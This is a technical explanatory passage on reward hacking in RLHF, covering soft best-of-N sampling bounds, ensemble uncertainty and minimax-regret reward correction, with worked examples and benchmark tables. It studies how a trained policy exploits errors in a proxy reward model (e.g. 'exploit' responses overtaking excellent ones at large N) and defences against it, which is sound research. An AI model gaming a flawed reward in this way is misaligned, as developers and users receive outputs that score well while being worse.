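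Even the part of the error that differs between reward models is hard to measure. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%. One can instead calculate the uncertainty in a single model's last layer, but this estimate also needs to be calibrated, so that responses with higher estimated uncertainty have larger errors. Hahami and colleagues note that the usual training loss works against calibration because it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

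The formula also uses β twice, for the distance from the reference policy and for the adversary's cost. The paper sets the two equal for simplicity but says they can differ.

### Soft best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling needs no further training of the policy. It can return a response only if that response is among the N samples from the reference, so the response's probability is at most N times its probability under the reference, however much the reward model overrates it. The coverage coefficient is therefore also at most N, and overstatement is at most σ·√(N − 1).

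This cap helps a great deal in the three-response example.

| N | Excellent | Exploits | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 57% | 10% | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | −0.26 |

The selection depends only on how the proxy ranks the responses, so an exploit with a score of 5 does no more damage than one with a score of 1.1. But N still has to be chosen well, and 1,000 is too large here.

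Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for soft best-of-N, which picks among the samples by the logit rule, the KL divergence from the reference is at most

log(N/(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/β))).

For N = 100, the limit is 4.6 nats at R/β = 10 and 1.0 nat at R/β = 1. As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the KL-penalised logit policy, whereas ordinary best-of-N approaches a best response to the proxy.

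Their regret bound limits how far the method's true reward falls below the best achievable. Let C∗ be 1 divided by the reference's probability of giving a truly best response, and let Ĉ be the same for the responses that the proxy ranks highest. The regret is at most

√ε·(√Ĉ + √C∗) + R·√(2·log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N)) + β·log C∗.

The three terms come from the reward error, the limited number of samples and the smoothing. They are 0.20, 0.14 and 0.05, respectively, when R = 1, Ĉ = C∗ = 100, ε = 0.0001, N = 10,000 and β = 0.01.

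The error measure is ε = β·log E₀[exp(e²/β)], so this bound again depends on an exponential average. At high β, ε is close to the mean squared error, and as β goes to zero it approaches the largest squared error. If the reward model is off by 1 on one response in a million, ε is 0.002 at β = 0.1 and 0.86 at β = 0.01. The bound for ordinary best-of-N contains the largest squared error, so smoothing gives a smaller bound on regret when big errors are rare, though this doesn't prove that the regret itself is smaller.

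Aminian and colleagues also tested the method on a one-billion-parameter model, using another language model's ratings as the measure of true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. Using the bound requires knowing the reward error under the reference and how often the reference gives the best responses. Choosing N and β by experiment instead requires some true scores.

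### Robust regret

Wang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but leaves the reward uncorrected, because using the penalty is equivalent to maximising the same reward over a smaller set of policies. They propose correcting the reward for its possible errors instead.

Wang and colleagues assume that, for each prompt, the absolute errors in the proxy reward add up to at most δ over all possible responses. The standard robust approach picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy under the same errors. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and δ = 2.

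| Approach | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case reward | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 52% | 47% | 2% |

In the standard approach, the worst case lowers the reward of whichever response the policy gives most often, so at this δ the policy gives every response equally often, whatever the scores. In the regret approach, the worst case raises the reward of a response that the policy rarely gives. The policy needs to put only a little probability on the third response, because an error of the same size would make either of the other two even better.

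The training algorithm adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy gives too rarely, and increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods in their experiment with a half-billion-parameter policy. The gains are averages over five runs.

| Method | Peak gain in gold score | KL divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |
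| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble average minus variance | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 33 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

Both ensemble rules and the standard robust approach did worse than plain GRPO, so a pessimistic correction can do worse than no correction. But the experiment doesn't test the argument against the KL penalty, because none of the compared runs used a standard KL penalty. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to estimate δ and tune the other settings, so their method relied on information about the error that a developer would have to get from human raters.

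The regret guarantee for a corrected reward also assumes that the reward model's total error is within the budget δ. A reward model that is off by 0.01 on each of a million responses already has a total error of 10,000, and a language model has far more than a million possible responses. With a budget large enough to cover them all, the exact solution approaches choosing uniformly among all possible strings. The algorithm avoids this by rescaling the budget to the small group of responses it samples, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

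Shrinking the policy set and correcting the reward also overlap, since optimising with a KL penalty is equivalent to optimising for the worst case over changed rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need both kinds of protection, because weaker optimisation leaves an unreliable reward unfixed and a reshaped reward still fails under very strong optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists designing objectives that are robust to a wrong reward among the field's most important open problems.
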